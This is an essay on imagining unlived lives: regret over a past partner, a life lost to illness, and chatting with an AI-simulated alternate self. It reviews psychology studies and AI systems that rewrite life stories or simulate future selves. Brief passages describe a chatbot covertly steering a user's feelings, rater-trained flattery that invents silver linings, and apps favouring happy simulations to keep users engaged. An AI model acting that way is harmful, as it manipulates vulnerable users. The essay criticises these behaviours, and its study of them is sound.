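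The participants also imagined life without their partner and with nobody in particular instead, whereas the nurse is imagining being on a terrace with Robin instead of Chris. Someone who is happily married tends to imagine a worse life when they remove their partner from it. Imagining a life with Robin can easily mean imagining a better one, and nothing in the study suggests that this would make the nurse fonder of Chris.

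A chatbot could suggest the exercise if the nurse says that the marriage is good but has come to feel ordinary, and it should explain what the exercise is for. If it started asking how the nurse might never have met Chris, without saying that the aim was to make them more content, it would be steering them without their knowledge. Even if the nurse felt more satisfied after twenty minutes of writing, that would not show that Chris was the better choice.

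### The feeling that it was meant to be

Imagining alternatives can also make actual events seem more meaningful. *From what might have been to what must have been* (Kray, George and colleagues, 2010) reports four experiments on this. PsyBlog's *What Might Have Been* (2013) describes the first, in which students thought about the events that had led them to their college. Half of them then wrote about all the ways those events could have gone differently. These students rated their choice of college as more significant and meaningful in their lives than the other half did.

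Another experiment asked people about a turning point in their lives. One answer, according to Business Insider, was "The day I met my current husband." People found the turning point more meaningful after imagining how things might have gone without it than after thinking directly about what it meant.

Kray and colleagues identified two separate reasons. People who imagined alternatives noticed more good consequences of what had actually happened, such as meeting a husband because of a broken leg. They also came to feel that the event was fated. In *'Counterfactual' thinkers are more motivated and analytical, study suggests* (2010), Kray calls this sense of fate ironic, because one might expect that thinking about how easily life could have gone another way would make it seem more accidental.

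It also appears to conflict with research on hindsight, in which neuropsychologists who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis became less inclined to see the real one as obvious. But the two feelings can go together, since someone can conclude that meeting Chris was extremely unlikely and take this as a sign that something more than chance was involved.

That inference is a mistake. Suppose the nurse could have married any of 200 people, each equally likely. The chance of marrying Chris was 1 in 200, but so was the chance of marrying each of the others. An outcome that unlikely was certain to happen, and any of the 200 could have looked like fate afterwards.

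The college experiment gives another reason for doubt. The students who wrote about alternatives felt differently because of what the researchers asked them to write, not because they had reached college by a more fated route than the others. A feeling is evidence for fate only if people are more likely to have it when events really are fated, and the writing task produced this feeling whether or not they were. If the nurse had married Robin, the same task would probably have made *that* marriage seem meant to be.

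The nurse may still be right to find meaning in the fact that Chris's injury brought them closer. That benefit is real even if nobody planned it, and a chatbot can help the nurse notice it without adding that everything happens for a reason.

### When "if only" leads to a plan

According to the functional theory of counterfactual thinking, which Kai Epstude and Neal Roese set out in 2008, "if only" thoughts mainly help people correct their behaviour. For example, someone who fails an exam might think, "If only I had started revising earlier, I would have passed." They see a cause they can control, form an intention to start earlier next time, and act on it.

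Byrne reviews evidence for each step. Pilots who had been in near-accidents imagined what they could have done differently and made specific plans to avoid a repeat. In a blackjack game, people who expected to play again came up with more counterfactuals than those who didn't. People who thought about how they could have done better on a set of anagrams persisted longer with the next set, and solved more of them, than people who thought about how they could have done worse.

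People can face another exam, landing or anagram, but Robin won't propose again, so "If only I had said yes" doesn't give the nurse anything to do next time. The theory applies to the nurse only if the thought includes something the nurse can still do. "If only I had married Robin, I would have kept writing poetry" does, because the nurse can write poetry while married to Chris.

### When "if only" goes round in circles

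Without such an outlet, "if only" thinking can become rumination, in which people repeatedly go over their distress without getting closer to solving the problem. Howlett and Paulus report that people prone to regret tend to have more symptoms of depression. They also describe a possible vicious circle in which thinking about what might have been lowers a person's mood, which brings on more such thoughts.

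Byrne cites a study of people who had lost a child or partner in a car accident. Those who were still imagining alternatives months and years later were the most distressed. In other research, people with severe depression imagined alternatives that seemed unreasonable to others.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The bereaved people may have kept imagining alternatives because they were so distressed, rather than become distressed because they kept imagining them. In the vicious circle, each would cause the other. So the research doesn't establish that a conversation about Robin would make the nurse depressed. It doesn't refute the functional theory either, because imagining alternatives can be useful when it leads to a plan, even if it can be harmful when it only leads to more imagining.

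People who imagine having *acted* differently tend to feel more guilt, while those who imagine having been a different kind of *person* tend to feel more shame. "If only I had said yes" is therefore easier to live with than "If only I weren't such a coward." A chatbot trying to sound sympathetic could easily turn the first thought into the second by agreeing that the nurse has always been afraid of commitment.

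Repetition is a particular risk with a chatbot. Most friends would say something or change the subject by the fourth evening of talking about Robin, but a chatbot can produce a new version of the terrace scene every night. If it doesn't remember earlier conversations, it won't detect the repetition.

### Fifteen days of regrets and plans

*Breaking Negative Cycles* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to turn repeated regrets into plans. People recorded spoken diary entries on their phones about a regret or wish that kept coming up. Every five days they reread the entries on a website, where a module called WhatIf-Planning prompted them to consider what they could have done differently. They then wrote "if-then" plans, which link a situation to a response. Someone who regrets shouting at their partner might write, "If we start arguing about money, then I'll suggest a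 walk before we go on."

Twenty people, most of them in their twenties, used the system for 15 days. Half received simple open questions. The other half received more detailed prompts based on the psychologist James Gross's account of the points at which people can influence an emotion, from avoiding a situation to reinterpreting it.

Across both groups, scores rose on a questionnaire about coping flexibility, the ability to notice that a way of coping isn't working and switch to another. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.039 after correction for testing two outcomes), but it did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with detailed prompts produced more alternatives each time (3.6 compared with 2.0) and nearly twice as many plans. They also reported carrying out about one more plan in each five-day period.

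Because both groups used WhatIf-Planning, the study can't show that the module caused the improvement. Keeping a diary, meeting a researcher every five days, or the passing of two weeks might have been enough. The random assignment does allow a comparison of the two sets of prompts, but each group had only ten people.

The participants also had easier problems than the nurse. Kim and colleagues chose regrets that came up several times a week and that people thought they could act on. They excluded people with suicidal thoughts or with psychiatric conditions that might interfere, so the study provides little evidence about the people most at risk from rumination. Even among those included, someone in the group given open questions complained of repeating themselves and not moving forward. Several people in both groups found it harder to think of new alternatives over time.

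No AI suggested alternatives or plans in this study, though Kim and colleagues intend to test a version in which one does. An AI could always suggest more ideas, but it is unclear whether people would carry out plans they hadn't thought of themselves. Kim and colleagues also worry that such help could undermine users' control over their own decisions.

Imagining refusing Robin would not have qualified for the study, but imagining "I come home from a late shift and we don't speak" might have. The sensible way for the nurse to use this method is to start from the present marriage and leave out the proposal.

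### Whether one of the lives has to be better

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to doubt that the nurse's question must have an answer, even one that nobody can find. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* explains that Chang thinks people misunderstand hard choices when they treat them as problems of missing information. In her view, the options in a truly hard choice are "on a par", which means that neither is better overall, even though they lead to very different lives.

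Being on a par is different from being equal. If the lives with Robin and Chris were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it better. The nurse should then prefer the life with Chris if it came with a slightly larger garden. Most people would find that absurd, because the garden is too trivial to settle the matter. So the lives were not equal, and if neither was better, Chang concludes that they must stand in some fourth relation.

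An obvious objection is that one life may have been better and the nurse just doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still won't be able to tell after slipping a postcard into one of them, but one suitcase may still be heavier. Chang replies that the puzzle remains even when ignorance isn't the problem. A person who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither better, and still find neither better when the tea is made slightly more fragrant. But the nurse has experienced only one of the marriages, so ignorance is plainly part of their problem.

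The nurse also asked about being *happier*, which is narrower than having a better life. One marriage might have made the nurse happier even though the two lives were on a par overall, for instance if the happier life meant giving up nursing. A chatbot should find out whether the nurse means happiness or a better life overall before it discusses either.

L. A. Paul, another philosopher, argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a common way of choosing, imagining each option and asking which one you would prefer, fails for some major choices, such as whether to have a child. People can't know what the experience will be like until they have it, and having it may change the preferences they used to choose.

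The same difficulty arises when someone looks back. Suppose Chris comes from a large family, and after sixteen years the nurse can't imagine a Sunday without a full table. Robin is a geologist who moves every two years. Married to Robin, the nurse might have come to love moving and find those Sundays suffocating. Each version of the nurse would prefer their own life, and there is no third version, with values that neither marriage shaped, to decide between them.

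One response is to ask how satisfied other people are with each kind of life, instead of relying on one's own imagination. Paul worries that people who do this base a deeply personal decision on statistics about strangers. That matters less for the nurse, who isn't deciding anything about Robin, but the comparison would require statistics about marriages like these two, which nobody has.

Neither argument applies to every pair of lives. If Robin had been violent, the two marriages would not have been on a par, and the chance that the nurse might have got used to the violence would not count in favour of marrying Robin. The same is true if Chris is violent now. A chatbot that answers every question about partners with "neither life is better" is giving an empty hedge in philosophical terms.

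### Two bad replies and a better one

A chatbot that wants to reassure the nurse might say:

> You would have been miserable with Robin. You said no for a reason, and it led you to Chris, which is where you were meant to be.

The nurse had a reason to refuse someone at 26, but that doesn't prove that twenty years together would have been miserable. The reply's last clause relies on the feeling of fate that Kray and colleagues produced with a writing task. The reply may also do harm if the nurse was about to say that the marriage to Chris is in trouble, because it implies that the matter is closed.

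A chatbot that follows the nurse's wistful tone might say instead:

> It sounds as though you missed your chance. What you had with Robin was rare, and part of you has always known it.

This has no more evidence behind it, and it could lead the nurse to do something drastic, such as leaving Chris or writing to Robin. Even if the nurse would have been happier with Robin, it wouldn't follow that they should leave Chris now, when Robin is 20 years older and married to someone else. "Part of you has always known it" is worse, because it presents the chatbot's guess as the nurse's own knowledge, and the nurse can't easily disprove it.

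A better reply would leave the direction open:

> I can't tell you whether you'd have been happier with Robin, and I don't think anyone could. You'd be comparing sixteen real years, including the bad weeks, with an imagined marriage that never had any. You might also have come to want different things in that life. What were your reasons for saying no at the time? And what do you miss when you picture that life now?

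The second sentence applies to any unlived marriage, so it doesn't depend on a claim about Robin. It makes the imagined life a little less attractive, but only by mentioning what the nurse left out, and it leaves open that the marriage might have got through its bad weeks very well. "You might have come to want different things" summarizes Paul's argument. The chatbot asks about the nurse's reasons because people who feel that a decision was justified tend to regret it less. It doesn't suggest any reasons itself, and the nurse may remember good ones or find that there weren't any.

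The last question looks for something the nurse can still act on. Suppose they answer that Robin used to read their poems, and that nobody has asked about their writing for ten years. The chatbot could then say:

> That sounds like something you could have again without settling the question about Robin. Does Chris know that you miss it? If you'd like to start small, you could write in the half hour after your Thursday shift, for example.

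This is an if-then plan, and the nurse can turn it down. It may not be enough, because the nurse might miss Robin rather than the poetry, or miss the self they once expected to become, and no writing habit can make up for that loss.

The chatbot should respond differently to other answers. If the nurse says they are afraid of Chris, it should stop discussing Robin and help the nurse get to safety. If the nurse says they are happy and only wondered because of the photographs, it can offer a story about the geologist's spouse and label it as invented. If it can see that this is the fifth night the nurse has asked, it should say so and ask whether talking about Robin is helping.

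## A life without the illness, and the selves people give up

Unlike the nurse who turned down Robin's proposal, someone who asks "Who would I be if I had not fallen ill?" usually has no decision to look back on. In this invented case, the user is a 36-year-old map editor. At 23 they were training as a mountain guide when multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord, began to affect their balance. They didn't choose the illness, so imagining life without it can't help them choose better next time.

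The editor may be grieving for the person they expected to be. If so, research on how people revise their life stories is more useful than research on prediction. A chatbot could still treat the question as a request for a forecast and answer that the editor might have ended up at a desk anyway, since some trainee guides never qualify and others leave after a few seasons, but the editor probably knows this.

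### Life stories and possible selves

Psychologists use the term "narrative identity" for the evolving life story a person uses to explain how they became who they are. *The Episodic Man* (McAdams, 2021) describes how people begin in adolescence to join separate memories into an account of who they are and where they are going. They tell parts of this story to others and change it in response to how the listeners react. A chatbot that discusses the illness becomes one of these listeners. If it asks only about the mountains, the thirteen years since the diagnosis may start to seem like something that happened after the main part of the story was over.

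The story also includes the futures a person imagines. In 1986 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius introduced the term "possible selves" for people's ideas of who they might become. A lost possible self is one that a person once expected or hoped to become but no longer can. The editor's lost possible self is a guide who lives in an Alpine valley and knows all the hut wardens by name.

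No record exists of what the editor's life would have been like without the illness, but the editor remembers the life they hoped for. Their memory may have changed over thirteen years, but they are still a far better source on that hope than a chatbot is.

### Stories in which bad turns to good

A redemption story begins badly and ends well, such as "The illness ended my training, but it taught me patience." Psychologists call the reverse a contamination story, as in "I was about to qualify, and then the illness spoiled everything."

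McAdams reports that people whose life stories emphasise redemption, belonging and control over their own lives tend to have better mental health, even after researchers account for personality traits. Stories in which good events turn bad tend to go with depression and anxiety. These links could run in either direction, since depressed people may tell gloomier stories.

Studies that follow people over time provide better evidence. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* (Mansfield, Carrington and Shaw, 2025) summarises several. In one, newly recovering alcoholics described their last drink, and those who told it as a redemption story were more likely to be sober several months later. In another, people who explored bad experiences openly and described how they had changed for the better became more mature and more satisfied with life over almost ten years.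 Among therapy clients, stories that emphasised their own control came before improvements in mental health.

Mansfield and colleagues take such results as a sign that how people make sense of events affects what happens to them later. The story came before the months of sobriety, so sobriety can't have produced it. But a drinker with a milder addiction and a supportive family might both tell a more hopeful story and find it easier to stay sober. Illness raises the same problem, because people whose symptoms are easing have more reason to give their story a happy ending. The editor's disease may still get worse, so any ending would be premature.

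### Asking people about the selves they lost

The psychologist Laura King and her colleagues asked three groups of adults a question much like the editor's: parents of children with Down syndrome, women who had divorced after more than 20 years of marriage, and gay men and lesbians. King and Hicks review the results in *Whatever Happened to "What Might Have Been"?* (2007). All the participants described the best future they could now imagine. The parents and the divorced women also described the best future they had imagined before the child's birth or the divorce, and the gay and lesbian participants described the best life they could have had if they were straight.

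The third group differs from the others because being gay is not an illness or a bereavement. King and Hicks (2006), in *Narrating the Self in the Past and the Future*, point out that some of these participants may never have thought of themselves as straight, so a straight life was not always a lost goal. They would still have known its advantages.

The researchers measured the *salience* and *elaboration* of each imagined self. Salience was how often participants said they thought about it and how easily it came to mind. Elaboration was how detailed, vivid and emotional independent raters found the written description. An imagined self can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a medical student may think constantly about becoming a doctor but have only a vague idea of a doctor's day.

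King's group also measured happiness and "ego development", the complexity of a person's view of themselves and the world. People who score highly on ego development recognise conflicting feelings in themselves and accept that a big question may have several good answers. Participants completed sentences such as "What gets me into trouble is…", and trained raters scored their answers. The researchers treated happiness and ego development as two sides of maturity. They chose ego development partly because it is unrelated to happiness, so it could show whether a painful subject had any other benefit.

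In all three groups, people who thought more about their *current* best future were happier. Among the divorced women and the gay and lesbian adults, those who thought more about the lost self were less happy, more distressed and more regretful. Other researchers have found something similar about rumination.

The results were different for how vividly people described the lost self. Among gay and lesbian participants who thought about the straight life equally often, those who described it more vividly scored higher on ego development. Parents who described the life they had expected in detail were more likely to say that they had grown through raising their child. One mother had pictured her son as a blond boy on a Californian beach who would reach every milestone "effortlessly". Among the divorced women, those who gave more detail scored higher on ego development only if some time had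 passed since the divorce. Soon after a divorce, a woman may describe her old plans vividly just because she remembers them well.

Two years later, the gay and lesbian adults who had written more detailed accounts had also gained more in ego development, even after the researchers controlled for starting scores, age, education and social class. The divorced women showed a similar pattern, which again depended on the time since the divorce. But the accounts barely predicted who would be happy two years later.

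King and Hicks find it paradoxical that the happiest and most mature people could vividly describe a life they rarely thought about. This suggests that, for the editor, describing the guide's life once, in full, may be quite different from returning to it every night.

The study doesn't show that describing a life without the illness would help the editor. The researchers did not randomly assign people to write detailed or brief accounts, so the people who wrote more may have been developing faster for other reasons. Scores for elaboration and ego development also both depend on what people write, so a fluent writer may do well on both. Many people also drop out of such studies. *Stories of Life Transition* (2000), a companion study of how parents learned that their child had Down syndrome, began with 87 parents, and only 42 returned two years later.

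King's participants had to remember what they had wanted and put it into words. A chatbot could describe the guide's life more vividly than most people can, but if the benefit comes from doing that work oneself, the editor would miss it by having the chatbot write the description.

### People who don't live by a story

The philosopher Galen Strawson would question the whole approach. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), he rejects the claims that people normally experience their lives as stories and that they ought to. He calls himself "Episodic", meaning that he knows he has a past but has little sense that the self he is now was there in it. He thinks Episodic people can live perfectly good lives, and that pressing them to find a story in their experience can do harm.

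McAdams accepts part of this. McAdams came to believe, while writing a psychological biography of Donald Trump, that Trump has little or no narrative identity, and concluded that people differ in how far they see their lives as stories. One public figure can't show how common it is to have so little narrative identity. McAdams's portrait of Trump is very unflattering, but Strawson's own case suggests that an episodic outlook can exist without any of the faults McAdams describes.

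Research on life stories may also miss such people. Mansfield and colleagues asked students to describe a turning point in their lives, and excluded the quarter whose answers they could not code, for example because the answer was no longer than a sentence. Some of those students were probably in a hurry, but others may not think of their lives as having turning points.

How people tell their life stories also varies by culture. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas (2018), in *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*, asked 96 students to tell their life stories in about 15 minutes, 24 each from a provincial Turkish town, Istanbul, Turkish families in Frankfurt and German families in Frankfurt. Students in Turkey included more family events and explained less about how they had become who they were. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas argue that a coherent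 personal story suits societies that expect people to make their own way, and matters less where family and social roles define a person.

Some of the difference may have other causes. The German students' parents averaged 13.5 years of education, compared with 7.3 for the provincial Turkish students' parents. The raters could tell which group each speaker belonged to, and one of them knew what the study predicted. Still, a chatbot shouldn't assume that the self a user has lost is defined by a career. Another person with the editor's illness might think instead of the daughter she would have been, one who looked after her parents.

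### The pressure to find a silver lining

Mansfield and colleagues describe redemption as a cultural template in the United States, where listeners prefer redemption stories and the people who tell them. But people there use the template for fewer than half of their important memories. In a British study, people who imagined living through a national tragedy were just as likely to describe carrying on with lasting emotional scars as growing from it.

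Mansfield and colleagues found that American and British students told redemption stories about equally often, and that these stories had similar links to well-being in both groups. But they compared 107 students in the United States with only 25 in Britain, a quarter of whom were citizens of other countries, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

If the people who rate a chatbot's replies share the American preference, training on their ratings could teach it to find a benefit in every illness. It might tell the editor, "You'd never have become so patient if you hadn't been ill." There is no evidence for this counterfactual, though it sounds kind, and the editor has to either agree or seem bitter.

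In *Stories of Life Transition*, parents who gave their stories happy endings tended to be happier. Ego development and reported growth tended to be higher in parents who described how the news had forced them to change the way they saw the world. King and Hicks value the *struggle* to find something good in a loss, and they worry about people who deny that they have lost anything. One happy and mature gay man in their review thought that he would have been "much more contented, peaceful, and happy" as a straight person. He acknowledged that loss but also saw a gain, because he doubted that he would otherwise have done the hard work of accepting himself.

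If the editor says that the illness taught them patience, a chatbot has no reason to dispute it, but the chatbot shouldn't suggest that lesson before the editor does.

### Two systems that rewrite the user's story

In 2026 two research groups reported results from AI systems that rewrite people's accounts of their own lives. Both systems leave the events largely unchanged and alter how the user tells them, rather than inventing a life the user didn't live.

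The first is a piece of interactive fiction that Kommers, Hemment and colleagues built and tested in *The House with a Million Windows* (2026). The user walks through a wood at night and meets a Gatekeeper, who offers shelter in exchange for a true story of up to 300 words. Inside the house, the user looks through three windows, and at each one a language model retells the story in the style of a famous author. The Jane Austen version, for example, is full of irony and misunderstandings. The user can ask for corrections and see the rules behind each version. At dawn, the Gatekeeper asks the user to tell the story again in their own words.

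Forty people from Britain and Ireland answered a questionnaire about narrative identity before and after using the system. Their average score rose from 4.55 to 4.75, an increase very unlikely to arise by chance. Their second stories were more positive overall but also contained more language of sadness, fear and anger, so the system did not just teach people to focus on the positive.

The study had no control group, so writing about one's life twice in an hour might have had the same effect without any AI. Kommers and colleagues also didn't check whether the change lasted. And the questionnaire measures how much people rely on stories to understand themselves, so Strawson would probably ask why a higher score is better.

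Ten experts in AI and narrative also tried the system. Most found the AI's prose clichéd, and some found it annoying or offensive given what they had written about. But one thought a wrong version could be useful because it provokes people to disagree, and so to think harder about what really happened. This seems to work only because the user writes the last version.

The second system gives the AI the last version instead. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, had 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time of the experiment in 2024, then rewrote each account to be more constructive, still using "I" as if the participant had written it. The participants rated their feelings and the text before and after reading the new version:

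| Rating (1 to 5) | Average change |
|---|---|
| Negative emotions | −0.61 |
| Positive emotions | +0.05 |
| The text fits the person I want to be | +0.61 |
| The text fits the person I am now | −1.29 |
| The text feels like mine | −1.93 |

People had just finished writing about something stressful when they gave the first ratings, so their negative emotions might have faded anyway. The drop in the last row partly reflects the fact that the AI had written the new text. The comments are more informative. Some participants found it easier to accept a new perspective when it was written in the first person, and one felt less judged than by a therapist. Others felt that the text belonged to another self. One compared reading it to "watching myself act in a TV drama", and another wanted to ask the AI, "Why are you trying to be me?"

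One participant complained that the AI had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another, whose visa prevented him from visiting his family, called the AI's suggestion that he could find ways to stay connected "empty talk". The editor could easily react the same way, since no rewording will restore their balance.

Several participants said they would accept the same ideas from a separate voice that addressed them as "you". A more capable model could imitate a user's style much better than GPT-4o did, but this wouldn't necessarily solve the problem and might only make it harder for people to notice which thoughts weren't theirs.

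### Leaving the authorship with the user

A chatbot could answer the map editor like this:

> I'm sorry. You worked towards that life and lost it through no fault of your own. I can't tell you who you'd be now, but I'd be glad to hear what you were hoping for. How did you picture your life as a guide? If you'd rather talk about how things are now, we can do that instead.

The chatbot calls the loss a loss and doesn't look for a benefit in it. It says the editor had worked towards becoming a guide, not that they would have become one. It asks the editor to describe the lost self instead of writing the description, because the people in King's studies described their lost selves themselves. The reply's last sentence matters because people who think often about a lost self tend to be less happy, and the editor may already have thought about theirs enough this week.

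Suppose the editor describes roping clients together before dawn, and the look on a frightened client's face when they reached the hut. The chatbot could then say:

> You've said more about the frightened clients than about the summits. Is that the part you miss most, or am I reading too much into it?

The chatbot offers this as its own interpretation, which the editor can easily reject. If the editor says they miss the summits, the chatbot should take their word for it. If they confirm that it was the clients, the chatbot should still ask whether they want ideas before suggesting that they train volunteers. With the nurse, who can still write poems, it could move fairly quickly from discussing poetry to making a plan. The editor can't guide, so a quick substitute may sound like "empty talk".

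If the editor would rather have the chatbot write the story, it can write it as labelled fiction, using details the editor supplies and calling the guide "she" or "he" rather than "I". The editor can disown a separate character more easily, and is probably less likely to confuse it later with a real memory. The chatbot could also stop before the end and let the editor decide what happens to the guide.

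### Signs of acute distress

None of this research supports continuing the exercise with someone in acute distress. Yang and colleagues' participants reported no current mental health diagnosis or treatment, and Kommers and colleagues warn that psychologically vulnerable people should not use their system.

A user's sadness alone isn't a reason to stop talking about the life they might have had. They can cry about it and be in no danger, and if a chatbot answers every expression of grief with a helpline number, they may feel they have said something wrong. The conversation should change if the user talks about wanting to die, says that others would be better off without them, or starts saying goodbye. It should also change if they can no longer eat, sleep or look after themselves, or have stopped taking their medication because they want to be the person they were before.

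Some remarks are ambiguous. "The real me died when I was 23" could be an ordinary way of describing a loss, or it could be a sign of suicidal thoughts. The chatbot should ask:

> Do you mean that you're grieving for the life you had, or are you having thoughts of ending your life?

Studies have generally found no sign that asking about suicide gives people the idea. If the editor says they are grieving, the conversation can go on, but if they say they are thinking of suicide, the chatbot should stop discussing the guide's life, including any story it has half written. It should ask whether they are in immediate danger and whether anyone is with them. It should give them the number of a crisis line in their country, such as 988 in the United States, or tell them to call emergency services if they may act soon. It can also help them write a message to someone who could come over, and keep talking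 with them while they wait for a reply.

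## A conversation with the other self, and how simulated lives persuade

Some users would rather meet the person who lived the other life than hear about that life. In an invented case, a 34-year-old tax accountant writes to a chatbot, "Be the me who took the other road, and let me talk to you." At 19 the accountant turned down a place at a conservatoire, and their cello has been in a cupboard ever since. The chatbot can invent a cellist with the accountant's name and parents, and the accountant can ask whether the cellist is happy.

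Unlike a written story, a character who replies can respond to what the user says. If the accountant doubts that a cellist could afford a flat, the character can explain how they manage. If the accountant mentions a bad week at work, the character can bring it up later. Researchers have started to measure how much such simulations influence people, but they have mostly simulated futures rather than alternative pasts.

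### Apps that offer the unlived life

A company called EchoLabs says it is developing AI copies of its users that live out the choices the users didn't make. Ancell (2026), in *Multiverse platform wants you to watch AI clones*, reports from the company's website that each copy starts with a "what if" question, such as how life would have gone if the user had left home for Tokyo at 18. The copy then makes decisions, forms relationships and keeps a diary, and its life continues while the user sleeps. EchoLabs tells users they are "watching a parallel universe that started with you". As a sincere claim this is false, because the events don't exist until a language model writes them, though it is a good premise for fiction.

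*Parallel Life Simulator* is an app advertised on Product Hunt as a way to "meet the person you almost became". Users describe a moment when they nearly chose differently, and the app writes a literary portrait of their other self, including a letter from that self to the user. The first part is free, and the rest costs $4.99. The app's maker built it after repeatedly thinking about a city they had almost chosen.

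Unbecome works more like a game. The user describes a real episode, such as the year they were 28 and couldn't decide whether to quit their job, and the AI divides it into a series of choices. The user checks this outline, then goes back and chooses differently, and the AI improvises the consequences. The makers say every ending includes gains and losses, and the last scene brings the user back to reality. They also say the app is "not a rumination machine" and not therapy.

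These accounts come from the apps' makers, so they describe what the apps are meant to do rather than how they affect people. EchoLabs may never deliver its product, and Ancell found that it had only a couple of hundred followers on X. Ancell also suspects that the company would favour happy versions of the other life to keep users watching.

### An older self with invented memories

*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), a study from the MIT Media Lab, describes how to build such a character, a chatbot that plays the user at 60. Users between 18 and 30 described their lives so far, including a low point and a turning point, and what they hoped to achieve by 60. An image model added wrinkles and white hair to their photograph. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then turned their answers into "future memories". In one example, a user hopes to teach biology, and the older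 self has an invented memory of helping a struggling student pass the class.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote instructions that favoured a happy outcome. They introduced the older self as "successful" in the user's chosen career and told the model to offer "definitive advice and life lessons". They had the character mention at the start that the future might turn out differently, but also had it tell its happiest family stories from the past 30 years.

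The researchers tested the system on 344 people, who rated their feelings on a seven-point scale before and after. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points among those who talked to Future You and rose by 0.21 among those who only filled in the questionnaires. It fell by 0.12 among those who talked to an ordinary chatbot, but the difference between the two chatbots was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). People's sense of connection to their future self rose by 0.42 points among those who used Future You. It rose by 0.22 among those who only answered the questions about their lives, so describing their hopes may account for about half of the effect. The researchers found no significant effect on optimism or self-esteem, and they didn't check whether any of the changes lasted.

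The MIT Media Lab now offers a public version. Its website, *Future You*, includes the sample lines "Are you happy?" and "I'm proud of us."

### Several futures, all of them good

In December 2025, a team with several of the same members reported a trial with more lifelike characters and more than one future. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two real options. One participant was choosing between medical school and trading currencies full-time.

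Participants supplied a photograph, a voice recording and an account of their hopes. The researchers used these to make an avatar, a moving portrait that showed the person 30 years older and spoke in a copy of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the avatar's memories and its side of the conversation. The researchers designed the memories to show how each choice could lead to achievement, daily happiness and a sense of purpose. They wanted people to see "the best realistic version of each path", without the system deciding which path was better.

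One group met the self who had chosen option A, and another met the self who had chosen option B. A third group met both, and a fourth met both plus a self who had chosen an option C that the system invented. For someone deciding between medicine and engineering, option C might be a career as a bioengineering professor. The control group thought about their decision in their usual way. Before and after, everyone said which option they preferred.

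| Change in preference | With avatars | Control group | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to A after meeting only the A self | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Moved to B after meeting only the B self | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Moved to A or B after meeting both selves | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| Chose the option the system had invented | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The effects of a single avatar were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call them marginally significant, but elsewhere they write as if the trial had shown that a single avatar persuades people.

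The control figures are also inconsistent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues put the share of the control group who moved to option B at 5.3% in one comparison and 2.7% in another. The second figure is probably right, because the group had 37 people, so one person is 2.7% and two would be 5.4%. Adding 2.7% to the 8.1% who moved to A also gives the 10.8% who moved in total.

Some of the p-values also need caution. The result for two avatars corresponds to 13 of 38 people, compared with 4 of 37 in the control group. The p-value of 0.015 is the result of a one-sided test, which counts only an increase as evidence. The more common two-sided test gives about 0.026, which still meets the threshold. But for the option A avatar, the numbers are 7 of 38 and 3 of 37, and even a one-sided test gives about 0.17, so that effect is much less certain than it appears in the table.

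Of the 13 people who switched after meeting both selves, eight moved to A and five to B, so the conversations seem to have unsettled people's preferences without pushing them all towards one option. That could be a sign of useful reflection, or of how easily a persuasive speaker can sway an undecided 22-year-old. The trial measured what people said they preferred, not what they later did.

The result for option C may have a simpler explanation, since people sometimes take up an idea when they hear one. Nobody suggested a third option to the control group. The researchers could have tested this by giving another group the same suggestion in a single written sentence, without an avatar.

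The avatars didn't clearly help people feel better about deciding. People who met only the B self reported less conflict over the decision and a greater sense of control over their actions, but the changes in these measures did not differ significantly between the five groups. The sense of connection to a future self rose in every group, including the control group.

Participants valued the avatars' reasoning and sense of purpose more than their realistic appearance. The accountant's simulated life as a cellist might therefore be persuasive even in plain text.

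All of this concerns choices that people could still make. The accountant can't go back and accept the place at 19, so applying it to this case is an inference. A conversation with the cellist might influence a present decision, such as whether to leave accountancy, or it might only change how the accountant feels about the past 15 years.

The comparison would also be less fair. In the trial, both paths were imaginary and the researchers made both look good. The accountant would be comparing the best realistic version of a cellist's life with an actual life, including its January tax deadlines. Even a mediocre accounting career might have looked wonderful if Claude had written an imagined version of it too.

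### Stories that users help to write

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested another way to make an imagined life feel real. Their system helps people write stories about their own lives under different government policies. These stories also concern possible futures, but the experiments were much larger and better controlled than the avatar trial.

The user first answers questions about their circumstances. Four AI components, all using the language model GPT-4.1-mini, then do separate jobs:

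1. The first writes an opening in which the event begins to affect this particular person.
2. The second predicts what would happen to them next.
3. The third combines the opening and the predictions into a plot.
4. The fourth suggests the next few words whenever the user pauses, and the user can accept or ignore them.

The first experiment had 1,007 participants. The treatment group spent about six minutes using the system to write about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to the grants that train specialists. In the second experiment, which had 894 participants, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two control groups: one read a story by experts on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

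Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the problem felt to people's own lives and how much they supported policies to address it. The table gives the system's advantage over each control group in standard deviations.

| Compared with | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Policy support, science funding | Policy support, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
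| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.38 puts the typical user of the system at about the 65th percentile of those who read the expert's story. An advantage of 0.90 corresponds to about the 82nd percentile.

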